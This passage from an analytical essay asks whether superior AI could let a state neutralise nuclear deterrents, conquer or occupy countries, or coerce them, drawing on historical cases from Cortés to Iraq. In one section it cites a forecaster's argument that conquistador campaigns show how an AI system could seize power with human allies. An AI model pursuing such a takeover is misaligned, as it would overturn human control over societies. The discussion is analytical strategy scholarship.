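Current plans are much more modest but still very expensive. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. A state could also get around missile defences by using cruise missiles, nuclear torpedoes or a bomb smuggled into a port.

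### Three hundred warheads

Suppose the target has 300 warheads, about as many as France, and that a first strike destroys each with 99% probability, independently of the others. On average three survive. The chance that none survive is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

Now add defences that stop 90% of the survivors. Each warhead has a 1% chance of surviving the strike and then a 10% chance of getting through, so its overall chance of landing is 0.1%. The chance that at least one lands is

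1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

The defences would have to stop about 99.7% of the survivors to bring this below 1%. Under the break-even formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an attacker facing a 26% risk, and so a 74% chance of success, would need a prize worth at least 35% of the damage from retaliation, leaving out the fixed cost of attacking.

But many warheads share a missile or a submarine, so they survive or are destroyed together. The next table uses the same assumptions (300 warheads, a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and defences that stop 90% of surviving warheads) but groups the warheads differently.

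| How the warheads are grouped | Chance that none survive the strike | Chance that at least one lands | Average number landing, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 launchers with one each | 5% | 26% | 1.2 |
| 30 launchers with ten each | 74% | 18% | 1.7 |
| 3 submarines with 100 each | 97% | 3% | 10 |

Grouping gives the attacker a better chance of escaping unharmed but makes failure much worse. In the last row, a single missed submarine would leave 100 warheads, of which ten would probably land. Current American defences would let through far more. Even if all 44 interceptors engaged different warheads, they would stop only about 24 on average, and the other 76 would get through.

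The table also favors the attacker by assuming the same 99% chance of destruction for a submarine as for a silo. If the chance were 90% for each submarine, at least one of the three would survive in 27% of attacks.

A mistake in the intelligence could save many launchers at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's AI and half of the 300 single-warhead launchers survive. The overall chance that at least one warhead lands rises only from 26% to about 33%, but if the intelligence is wrong, 150 warheads survive and about 15 land.

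### Would a leader take the risk?

A state could not test a disarming first strike before carrying it out. Lalwani imagines officials telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe them, and then whether to risk cities on that belief. Winter-Levy adds that leaders may hesitate on moral or political grounds even when an attack looks likely to succeed, and notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

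Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI could increase this uncertainty. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes his view that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine", allowing nuclear deterrence to hold. For example, AI could design decoys to fool a particular kind of sensor or generate convincing radio traffic for launchers that do not exist. The attacker needs to be right about nearly everything, so the target only needs to create enough doubt to make an attack too risky. But deception depends on knowing what the attacker can detect, and a target unaware of a new kind of sensor might fail to hide its launchers from it.

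Compellence would weaken the disarming strike meant to back it up, because the leading state has to announce its demands. Pimpale thinks such a strike would be most feasible in peacetime and without warning, when the trucks are in their garages and only a few submarines are at sea. But a government that receives a threat can send out its trucks and submarines. Pimpale recognises that a public build-up might persuade the target to give in without a war, but would also give it time to find countermeasures. He expects the leading state, with its better AI, to answer those countermeasures faster than the target can devise them.

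Timing may be the biggest weakness in Pimpale's case. He estimates that breaking the target's deterrent would take two to five years once the leading state had a sufficient AI lead. The measured lag between American and Chinese models is less than a year, and fleets of satellites and interceptors are hard to hide. China could spend most of those two to five years building more missiles and improving its own AI.

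Winter-Levy sees more danger in a sudden improvement in how one side analyses the intelligence it already collects. Such a change might need no new satellites or factories, so the target might not notice it. Very rapid AI progress would make this more likely. He still expects armies and governments to adapt more slowly than the technology, since a plan with thousands of steps and no room for error needs extensive checking.

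### How much disarmament is enough?

Suppose a first strike and missile defences together stop 295 of 300 warheads. Specialists disagree about whether such a result would be worth having.

According to Winter-Levy, most academic experts think that being able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons matters only if a state can destroy nearly all of them. Even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States, so being able to destroy the other nine-tenths would change little. Trying to acquire that ability would also be dangerous, because it would push the rival to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert.

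The alternative view, known as damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. Its supporters think losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two. They also argue that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats, which could be useful even if it never attacks.

The two sides disagree partly about how harm increases with the number of warheads that land. In the earlier calculation, the leading state valued a concession at 20 and would lose 1,000 to full retaliation. If every warhead does the same harm, reducing the number that land from 300 to five cuts the loss to about 17, which is less than the concession is worth. The leading state could then press its demand even if it were sure of retaliation. But if the first five warheads would destroy most of what its leaders care about, the loss might still be 900, and the leaders should accept only about a 2% risk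 of retaliation, as before.

Better AI cannot settle which calculation is closer to the truth, because the answer depends on what leaders value. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments, and states already at war, to be more willing to absorb losses. A dictator may worry less about voters, but he has as much reason as an elected president to fear losing the capital. The academic view seems more convincing for a leading state that is otherwise safe and wants to expand its power, since losing even a few cities would far outweigh gains it could live without. Damage limitation makes more sense for a state that believes a nuclear attack on it is coming anyway.

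### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A leading state might gain a great deal of power without neutralising its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance", in which the state can project power widely and subdue adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds. The paper reserves "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. Technologies that could achieve this include sensors that reveal submerged submarines and missile defences that remove a rival's ability to strike back. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly counts a military advantage as decisive only if it undermines nuclear retaliation.

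Whether a weapon is subnuclear depends partly on how the target reacts. Hendrycks and colleagues classify a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear, because it would leave the country's nuclear arsenal intact. But a government whose power, water and hospitals had all failed might decide that its survival was at stake and use that arsenal. Russia's 2024 revision of its nuclear doctrine appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, according to Kristensen and Korda.

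A leading state could more safely exploit subnuclear dominance against countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib argue that a United States that lost the AI race could still protect its own territory, but probably could not use nuclear threats to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A leading state might therefore win many wars against its rivals' friends without attacking the rivals themselves.

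The leading state could also press a nuclear-armed rival through a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war to the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this a serious route to dominance but notes that nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear war. If each of 20 demands carried a 2% risk of nuclear war, the total risk would be about 33%.

Whether a state could gain a strategic monopoly would depend partly on the size and variety of its rivals' arsenals. If the strike is again 99% effective and defences 90% effective, and each warhead is on its own launcher, the chance that at least one warhead lands is about 6% for an arsenal of 60, like North Korea's. It is 46% for 620, the size of China's whole stockpile, and 83% for the 1,770 or so that Russia has deployed. A leading state could therefore have close to a strategic monopoly over North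 Korea while Russia and China could still deter it.

The forum essay ranks small nuclear powers similarly but puts China ahead of Russia, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its arsenal. On this view, nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to catch up. Russia has far more warheads than China but might be unable to use that time, and could eventually become too poor and technologically backward to maintain its position. That is plausible over decades, but North Korea has kept a working deterrent with an economy a tiny fraction the size of its enemies', so being far behind does not by itself make a nuclear state give up.

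## Conquest by technologically superior states

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many have no nuclear-armed ally. A leading state that wanted to conquer one of them would be in much the same position as earlier conquerors with superior weapons. Those conquerors usually won their battles but were less reliable at keeping what they took. Several of their most famous victories also depended on help unrelated to technology.

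### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* uses these campaigns to argue that a small force with a moderate edge can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who warns that he is no historian, was writing about an AI system seizing power. But a state with better AI than its neighbours would start from a much stronger position than Cortés did.

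Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped the Spaniards win fights in which they were heavily outnumbered. Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors, given Cortés's weapons and trained well, would not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each talked their way into a meeting with the emperor, took him hostage, and gave orders through him for months.

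The army that captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, was almost entirely Mesoamerican. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against at least 80,000 Aztec warriors. Lanchester's square law calculates a force's strength by multiplying its quality by the square of its numbers. Under this law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting 80,000 Aztecs in the open without allies would have needed 6,400 times the quality of their enemies to match them.

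Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcaltecs first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a refuge. They had reason to expect good terms, because a dominant city in Mesoamerica usually taxed the cities it defeated and left them to run their own affairs, but Spain was building an empire that it ruled directly. Tlaxcala negotiated some self-government for the rest of the century, but Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies once the Aztecs had fallen.

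Smallpox also helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* reports a theory that the disease arrived in 1520 with an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent against Cortés. Smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor within months of his taking power. Kokotajlo counters that the disease also struck Cortés's allies, and that the besiegers still had to fight their way into the Aztec capital against a huge army. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca Empire before Pizarro met its emperor.

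The political scientist Jason Sharman gives technology a much smaller role. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, he argues in *Empires of the Weak* that the conquistadors won in Latin America through alliances with small local kingdoms and the spread of European diseases. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that had transformed war within Europe, and that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states they met. This probably understates the role of weapons in Mexico. Cortés had 13 armed ships built for the lake around Tenochtitlan. No ally could have supplied these ships, which broke the Aztecs' control of the water and helped starve the city.

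People who accept the same facts about the Spaniards' local allies still disagree about what those facts imply. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence* that KatjaGrace led, one reader offered the Spanish conquests as an example of decisive strategic advantage, and another objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would have human allies as well. A leading state could also recruit allies by giving a target's enemies weapons and intelligence while they supply the soldiers. But the target would need to have bitter enemies nearby, and those enemies might be wary because they can read what happened to Tlaxcala after it allied with the Spaniards.

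Kokotajlo's third example avoids the problem of disease. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he completed his plan to control the ocean's trade. He also sought harbours that his ships could supply and defend, and did not try to conquer the empires inland.

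Even in Mexico and Peru, conquest continued long after the famous dates. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that play down technology and describe a conquest still unfinished decades later. Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and they held out at Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spaniards defeat their neighbours, then rebelled twice against Spanish rule.

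Centralised empires seem to have been the easiest to take over. The historian Alistair Hennessy contrasts the Aztecs and Incas, who fell quickly, with nomadic and jungle peoples who remained unconquered for centuries. An invader who captured the Inca emperor could use a chain of command that already reached millions of people, but peoples without an emperor or a capital had no equivalent to seize. A modern state whose ministries and banks depend on a few computer networks may have a similar weakness. However, its officials can stop obeying orders if they notice that they are false, whereas Inca governors could not easily disobey orders that came from their real emperor.

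### Omdurman and Adwa

Industrial weapons gave European armies a far larger edge in the 1890s than Cortés had. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener commanded about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops against roughly 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, Sudan's ruler. His army had modern rifles, artillery, gunboats on the Nile and more than 40 machine guns. The Khalifa's men charged across open ground in daylight. About 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

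The Battle of Omdurman lasted a morning, but the campaign had taken two and a half years, much of it spent building a railway across the desert to supply the army. The Khalifa could have reduced Kitchener's advantage by attacking at night, which Kitchener feared, or by fighting in the city's streets. Britain controlled Sudan until 1956, with Egypt as its nominal partner. It needed very few British soldiers because it recruited Sudanese ones and worked through local leaders.

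Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa on 1 March 1896, two years before Omdurman. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery abroad, some of them from Italy, and most of his roughly 100,000 men had firearms. The Italian army numbered about 17,000. Its commander sent his brigades forward through the mountains at night with poor maps. They lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them separately. Italy lost about 6,000 dead and 3,000 captured. Ethiopia probably had nearly as many dead, but its larger army could absorb the losses. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept its colony in Eritrea.

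Menelik took away Italy's edge by buying weapons, and a state that downloads an open-weight model today gets a similar benefit from the company that published it. But Ethiopia still could not make modern weapons itself when Italy invaded again in October 1935 with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and an arms embargo made it hard to buy anything comparable. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa seven months later. They never fully controlled the countryside, and British-led forces and Ethiopian fighters drove them out in 1941.

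### The Gulf War of 1991

Clare and Aschenbrenner both use the Gulf War to illustrate what a technological edge can do. Clare writes that the American advantage in precision-guided weapons and computing "proved overwhelming". In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won after 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner gives the death toll as 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq.

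Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave, but it stayed, although a huge and visibly better-equipped army was gathering on the border. Nearly six weeks of bombing followed. Iraq then accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over three weeks, but Washington rejected it and set a shorter deadline. Saddam Hussein ordered his army out only after the ground attack began on 24 February. The bombing may have brought him closer to withdrawing, but the coalition's threats had failed and it had to drive Iraq out by force.

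In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition liberated Kuwait, took part of southern Iraq in the process, and withdrew without trying to conquer the country. Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed and stayed in power for another 12 years. Lacquement (2020), in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later*, credits the United States with achieving its objectives quickly and at limited cost, but questions whether the war was an unequivocal success. The case is good evidence that a much better-equipped army can expel another from open desert, but it provides little evidence about whether the coalition could have governed Baghdad.

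American commanders nonetheless presented the war as a model of future warfare, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. The military analyst Stephen Biddle thought they had misread it, and in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) he tried to explain why the coalition's losses were so low. By his count, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. That was fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its lopsided victory of 1967. Every published forecast of the losses was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

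Biddle argued that air power alone could not explain this, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The elite Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks, and it fought back. The coalition's best ground equipment could not explain it either, because US Marines in 1960s tanks, without the Army's thermal sights or new armour, lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

Biddle's answer was that new technology let American forces exploit Iraqi mistakes. At the battle of 73 Easting, an American unit of nine tanks and 12 armoured fighting vehicles met the main Iraqi position in a sandstorm and destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had prepared their positions badly and posted no proper lookouts ahead of them. Biddle used detailed computer simulations of the battle to change one factor at a time. With skilled defenders in the same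 Iraqi tanks, the Americans suffered heavier losses. When he kept the Iraqi mistakes but removed the new American technology, American losses rose about tenfold.

Critics offered other explanations, and Biddle replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press thought that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. One of his examples was a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks seemed nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle pointed out that at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored only four to 11 hits there, so poor Iraqi shooting as well as armour had protected the Americans, and that four American tanks were knocked out anyway. He also noted that Press was explaining why the coalition won so decisively, which is an easier question than why so few of its soldiers died.

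Press's question matters at least as much to a would-be conqueror. The coalition would still have retaken Kuwait if it had lost ten times as many soldiers. But a leading state that expected such losses in every war would start fewer wars, and Biddle's evidence suggests that it could not count on beating a well-trained army with few losses.

Biddle thinks 1991 was so one-sided because the winning side had an edge in skill combined with an edge in equipment, and AI could change both. The mistakes at 73 Easting were basic ones that a competent adviser would spot. A target state could get such advice from a model that anyone can download, although drilling tank crews to act on it would still take months. Autonomous weapons would need no drilling because their skill would be in their software, so a leading state with better AI would have an edge in skill as well as in equipment.

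### Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001

In the next two wars the United States did try to replace governments. It began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. At first only a few hundred American special forces soldiers and intelligence officers were on the ground, directing air strikes for Afghan militias that had long fought the Taliban. The Taliban lost Kabul in five weeks and Kandahar, their last major city, in nine. As in Mexico, local allies supplied most of the fighters on the technologically superior side.

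Taliban leaders escaped to Pakistan, rebuilt their movement and fought on with rifles and home-made bombs. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 around 2011. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the war cost the United States about $2.3 trillion. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban retook Kabul. The Afghan army was much better equipped than the Taliban, but many of its units surrendered or went home.

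The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. They caught Saddam in December, and his party never returned to power. In that sense the conquest succeeded, but controlling the country proved much harder. The occupation authorities disbanded the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left several hundred thousand trained men without work, and an insurgency grew into a civil war. About 4,500 American service members had died by the time the troops left in 2011. Iran, which had not fought in 2003, gained a great deal of influence over the government that followed.

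Iraq's army was weaker in 2003 than in 1991, and American weapons were better. The second war was still much more expensive for the United States, because this time it had to decide who would run Iraq. Its technological advantage was greatest against tanks and command posts and smallest against insurgents who planted roadside bombs at night and worked ordinary jobs by day.

Measured by speed, conquest has become easier. Measured by how long control lasts, it has become harder.

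| Target | Time to take the capital or main cities | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519 | 28 months | Spanish rule for 300 years |
| Peru, 1532 | 1 year | 40 years of resistance, Spanish rule until the 1820s |
| Sudan, 1896 | 2.5 years | British control until 1956 |
| Ethiopia, 1935 | 7 months | Italian occupation for 5 years |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 9 weeks | Taliban return after 20 years |
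| Iraq, 2003 | 3 weeks | New government, US withdrawal after 8 years |

Six cases are too few to prove a trend, and the conquerors wanted different things. Spain meant to stay, while the United States was looking for a way to leave almost from the start. But rebels today also have advantages that the Aztecs lacked. Cheap rifles and explosives are widely available, neighbouring states often shelter and arm insurgents, and people expect to be ruled by their own nation. Disease was also destroying the population that Spain faced. By most estimates, Mexico's native population fell by more than three-quarters in the century after Cortés landed.

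### Soldiers per thousand

James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, drew on cases such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland to suggest a rule of thumb that controlling a troubled population takes about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, counting police and local forces as well as foreign soldiers. That ratio implies 500,000 personnel for Iraq's 25 million people in 2003. The coalition had about 160,000 troops in the country after the invasion, or between six and seven per 1,000 inhabitants. It had also just disbanded the Iraqi army, which might have made up the difference.

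Foreign soldiers also have to go home sometimes. If each spends one year in three abroad, keeping 500,000 in place takes an army of 1.5 million. For a country of 1.4 billion people, the rule gives 28 million before any rotation, more than 20 times the size of the active US military. (The two countries of that size, China and India, also have nuclear weapons.)

The rule is only a rough guide. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it against 171 campaigns and found no support for a threshold at 20. Recent wars don't fit it neatly either. Around 2011, foreign and Afghan forces together numbered about 15 for every 1,000 Afghans, and the government they were defending still fell ten years later. In Iraq, American and Iraqi forces came close to 20 per 1,000 in late 2007, when violence dropped sharply. But many Sunni tribes had changed sides by then, so it is unclear exactly how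 much the extra troops contributed.

The number also depends heavily on whether people resist. After 1945 the United States policed its zone of Germany with a constabulary of only about two per 1,000 inhabitants. The German state had surrendered, its army had been destroyed, and most Germans in the zone feared the Soviet Union more than they resented the Americans. A conqueror might need far fewer people than under the rule if the target's population decides resistance is hopeless or the alternative is worse.

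### Could machines do the occupying?

Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which millions of AI-controlled robots police a dictator's own population and AI systems check every citizen for dissent. If that worked at home, it might work in a conquered country too, though Aschenbrenner offers no evidence that it would. We can estimate how much would change by assuming that AI does a share of the work that Quinlivan's 20 people do, and that people do the rest.

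| Population | People needed at 20 per 1,000 | If machines do 90% | If machines do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |

If machines did 90% of the work, a medium-sized army could occupy Iraq. The whole active US military, about 1.3 million people, could occupy a country of 1.4 billion only if machines did at least 95%. If each robot replaced one person and cost $50,000, the 28 million robots needed for such a country would cost $1.4 trillion. That is less than the war in Afghanistan cost, but it excludes repairs, electricity and replacements for the robots that people would destroy.

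Surveillance is the easiest part of an occupation to automate. Cameras, phone records and drones can track far more people than human agents could, and AI can search the results. AI could also translate, which would have helped the American soldiers in Iraq, very few of whom spoke Arabic. It could handle much of the routine work of government, such as issuing permits and paying pensions. Searching a house, breaking up a crowd or guarding a power line requires a physical presence, and robots would have to become much more capable and reliable before they could take over most of these tasks.

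Watching a population is easier than finding the insurgents in it because insurgents, like missile launchers, are rare. If 25,000 fighters live among 25 million people, an AI system that identifies 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list about ten innocent people for each fighter. If the occupier arrests everyone on the list, some of the innocent people's relatives will take up arms. Having people check each name first would require the staff that the system was supposed to replace.

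Nobody has yet tried to govern a conquered country mainly with machines, so the evidence is indirect. China's campaign in Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people, is probably the closest case. From 2016 the authorities combined cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and a database that picked out people for investigation. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted job advertisements for about 90,000 new security posts in a single year, or nearly four for every 1,000 inhabitants. Surveillance technology made the repression more thorough, but it supplemented the police rather than replacing them. China also already governed Xinjiang through an existing bureaucracy, and it detained perhaps a million people. The AI of 2017 was far weaker than today's, so the case is a poor guide to how few police a state with future AI might need.

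Israel's barrier around Gaza shows the risk of depending on machines. It had sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, which helped Israel guard it with fewer soldiers. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras and guns, then broke through in dozens of places. An automated occupation would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and to hacking, on a much larger scale. A software flaw could disable every robot in the country at once, whereas human soldiers rarely all fail together.

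Machines would also remove some of the political limits on an occupier. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. Clare notes in a profile for 80,000 Hours that military leaders have at times resisted orders they considered tyrannical, and that autonomous weapons would undermine such resistance. For a democracy, the biggest change might be fewer casualties, because American deaths did much to turn voters against the war in Iraq, and losing robots would not have the same effect. A dictatorship worries less about voters, but it would gain an occupation force that could not mutiny or sympathise with the people it was guarding.

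People under occupation would also have AI. Clare acknowledges that new technology could make it easier to share information and support resistance. Insurgents with downloaded models could plan attacks and design drones, and a foreign sponsor could supply better models. The occupier would probably keep its advantage in a city where it controls the electricity, the phone network and the food supply. Its advantage would be smaller in mountains or forests, where there is little to monitor and robots are hard to recharge.

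### Does conquest pay?

A conqueror may hold a country and still lose money on it. But Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that industrial societies can be very profitable to a conqueror ruthless enough to repress them. Nazi Germany took more than a third of French output in some years of the war. Most French workers kept working, because they needed wages and the occupiers punished open resistance. Liberman also thought modern economies were in some respects easier to exploit than poor ones, because they produce a larger surplus and their railways and telephones help an occupier move troops and watch people.

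Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, replied that this is much less true of the most advanced economies today. Companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror captures only one stage of it and may lose supplies from the others. Investors leave, and in industries that depend on new ideas, people who resent their rulers can greatly reduce output by putting less thought into their work. A conqueror of Taiwan's chip factories, for example, would still need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, along with thousands of engineers willing to do their best work.

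Automation would weaken Brooks's argument about people. If AI could design the chips and run the factories, a conqueror would no longer depend on resentful engineers. Strikes would also lose much of their force. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect coal, German miners and railwaymen stopped work, and for months the occupiers got very little. Machines could have kept the mines open. But a captured factory would still need any parts it gets from abroad, unless the conqueror could make everything at home.

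Cheaper occupation would also improve the return. Suppose a territory produces 100 a year before a war and 60 a year afterwards. The conqueror takes 30% of the remaining output, or 18, and spends 12 on the occupation, which leaves 6. If the war cost 60, the return is 10% a year. If machines cut the cost of the occupation to 2, the conqueror keeps 16, and the return rises to about 27%.

AI would raise the return on peaceful investment too. If factories doubled once a year after AGI, as in Forethought's earlier estimate, spending the same 60 on new factories at home would return about 100% a year. A war for profit would then be a foolish investment, except to seize things that a growing economy needs and cannot build, such as land, mineral deposits and good sites for power stations. An AI boom could therefore make an industrial country a less attractive target and a thinly populated country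 with large reserves of copper or lithium a more attractive one.

The inhabitants would be worse off under either kind of conquest. Past conquerors who wanted to live off a country had some reason to keep its people fed and working. A conqueror who wants only a country's copper, and has machines to mine it, can expel the inhabitants or let them starve without losing revenue.

A leading state may have a motive other than profit. If it feared that a rival would overtake it, it might accept a loss of 60, or much more, to remove the danger. It would only need to destroy the rival's laboratories and chip factories and keep anyone from rebuilding them, which takes far fewer than 20 people per 1,000. It would not need to run the country well or even occupy all of it.

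## Compellence by technologically superior states

A leading state can try to make another country's government obey it and so avoid the expense of occupation. Britain did this to China in 1842, and the United States did it to Japan in 1854, both with small forces and a large technological edge. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about what it gained from them. In 2026 the United States used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, with very different results. None of the targets in these cases could retaliate with nuclear weapons at the time. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the ability to retaliate this way limits what even a much stronger state can demand, so these should be relatively easy cases for a coercer.

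### Britain and China, 1839 to 1842

In 1839 Lin Zexu, the Chinese emperor's commissioner in Canton, forced foreign merchants to hand over more than 20,000 chests of opium and destroyed them. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, sent an expedition to demand payment for the opium, settlement of Chinese merchants' debts, an island or secure trading rights, and equal treatment for British officials. He also wanted China to pay for the expedition.

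Britain's advantage was greatest on the water. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer built for the East India Company, drew only about six feet, so it could enter shallow rivers. Its steam power let it move against wind and current and tow sailing warships into range. Many Chinese forts had guns on fixed mounts that covered only the main channel, so British troops could land out of their reach and attack from behind. Britain had roughly 10,000 troops in the final campaign, while China's army of about 800,000 on paper was scattered across the empire.

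The first attempt at compellence failed. In the summer of 1840 the British captured Zhoushan, an island south of Shanghai, and sailed north to deliver their demands near Tianjin, the port closest to Beijing. An official named Qishan persuaded them to go back to Canton and negotiate there. In January 1841, after the British had taken some of Canton's outer forts, Qishan and the British envoy, Charles Elliot, agreed that Britain would get Hong Kong and six million silver dollars. Both governments rejected the deal, the emperor because he thought Qishan had given away far too much, and Palmerston because he thought Elliot had asked for too little.

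Elliot's replacement, Henry Pottinger, put pressure on the emperor by threatening Beijing's grain supply. In the summer of 1842 steamers helped tow the fleet up the Yangtze, and on 21 July British troops captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried much of the capital's grain. The fleet then anchored off Nanjing, landed soldiers and prepared to attack the city. The emperor's envoys signed a treaty on 29 August.

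China agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, cede Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and charge fixed tariffs. The British left the Yangtze after the first payment but kept Zhoushan and a small island near Xiamen until China paid the rest. Schelling thought lasting compliance would need a pledge like these islands.

The threat took so long to work partly because the emperor was poorly informed. His commanders often reported defeats as victories, and as late as 1842 he was asking officials where Britain was. Fearon's problem of private information usually concerns a strong state that cannot prove its strength, but Britain had proved its strength several times and the news had not reached the emperor, who had to decide. Once a British fleet was outside Nanjing, his commanders could not report that as a victory.

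The war achieved far more than 10,000 men could have achieved by conquest. China had about 400 million people, and by Quinlivan's rule of thumb, controlling them would have required eight million personnel. But the threat to Nanjing worked only because the British had already beaten every army sent to stop them, so compelling China still required a war.

Britain kept Hong Kong for 155 years and its legal privileges in China until 1943, but it needed more force to secure other parts of the treaty. Officials in Canton kept the British outside the city walls, and in 1856 Britain went to war again, soon joined by France. That war ended with the two armies in Beijing and China accepting demands that went beyond the 1842 treaty, for more ports, another indemnity and permanent foreign embassies in the capital.

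### Perry in Japan, 1853 to 1854

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy obtained a treaty with Japan without a battle. For more than two centuries, the shogun's government had limited Western trade to a single Dutch post at Nagasaki. Perry arrived near the mouth of Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, on 8 July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He carried a letter from President Millard Fillmore asking for trade, good treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and ports where American ships could buy coal and supplies.

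Japanese officials told Perry to take the letter to Nagasaki. He refused, threatened to land and deliver it himself, and sent boats to survey the bay toward the capital. After the government accepted the letter, he left, promising to come back in the spring with more ships. He returned in February 1854 with about twice as many. On 31 March the two sides signed the Treaty of Kanagawa, which opened the ports of Shimoda and Hakodate for supplies, protected shipwrecked sailors and allowed an American consul. Perry dropped the demand for a full trade agreement.

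Perry succeeded where another American officer, James Biddle, had failed in 1846, even though Biddle's two sailing ships carried more guns than Perry's first squadron. When the Japanese refused Biddle's request for trade, he left, because he had been ordered not to provoke hostility. Perry's orders gave him little more freedom. They allowed force only in self-defence, since the president could not declare war without Congress. But Perry behaved as though he might attack, and the Japanese had no way of knowing what his orders were.

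The shogun's government knew what had happened to China in the Opium War. Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki had reported on it, and in 1842 the government relaxed a standing order to fire on foreign ships. Two years later the king of the Netherlands wrote to warn that Japan could suffer the same fate. Edo, the capital, had about a million people and got much of its rice by coastal shipping. A few steamers in the bay could have cut off that supply, as the British had threatened to cut off Beijing's by capturing Zhenjiang. According to the Japanese record of the 1854 talks, Commodore Perry mentioned that the United States had recently fought Mexico and captured its capital.

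Perry therefore benefited from Britain's earlier demonstration of force. The same logic applies in Schelling's story of the commander who burned a few villages and then negotiated with the rest, except that in Perry's case Britain used the force and the United States negotiated.

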